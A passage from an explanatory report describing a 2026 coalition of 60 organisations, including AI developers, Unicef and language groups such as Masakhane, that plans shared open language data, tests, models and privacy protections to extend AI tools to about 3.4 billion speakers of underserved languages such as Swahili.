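An international effort now covers several of these options. On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations announced a shared five-year goal in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They want AI tools to work in both speech and writing for about 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models cover poorly. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, Unicef, the World Bank Group, Senegal's telecommunications ministry, and language groups such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India. Meta and the Chinese developers of widely used open models are not on the list.

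The signatories plan to work in four areas:

1. They will build shared language data under open licences.
2. They will create tests that measure progress towards the goal.
3. They will turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use.
4. They will protect users' privacy, consent and control over their data.

Shared data addresses the stage where Swahili loses most. The focus on voice could also help, since recordings can capture languages that people speak every day but rarely write online. Developers may still not give the open data a useful share of training, though the amounts are small enough that doing so would take little compute.

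The announcement gives no budget and no target score for languages, and the coalition will work out its structure and governance over the coming year. The choice of tests will matter a great deal, because Swahili would already look almost finished on a translated exam.
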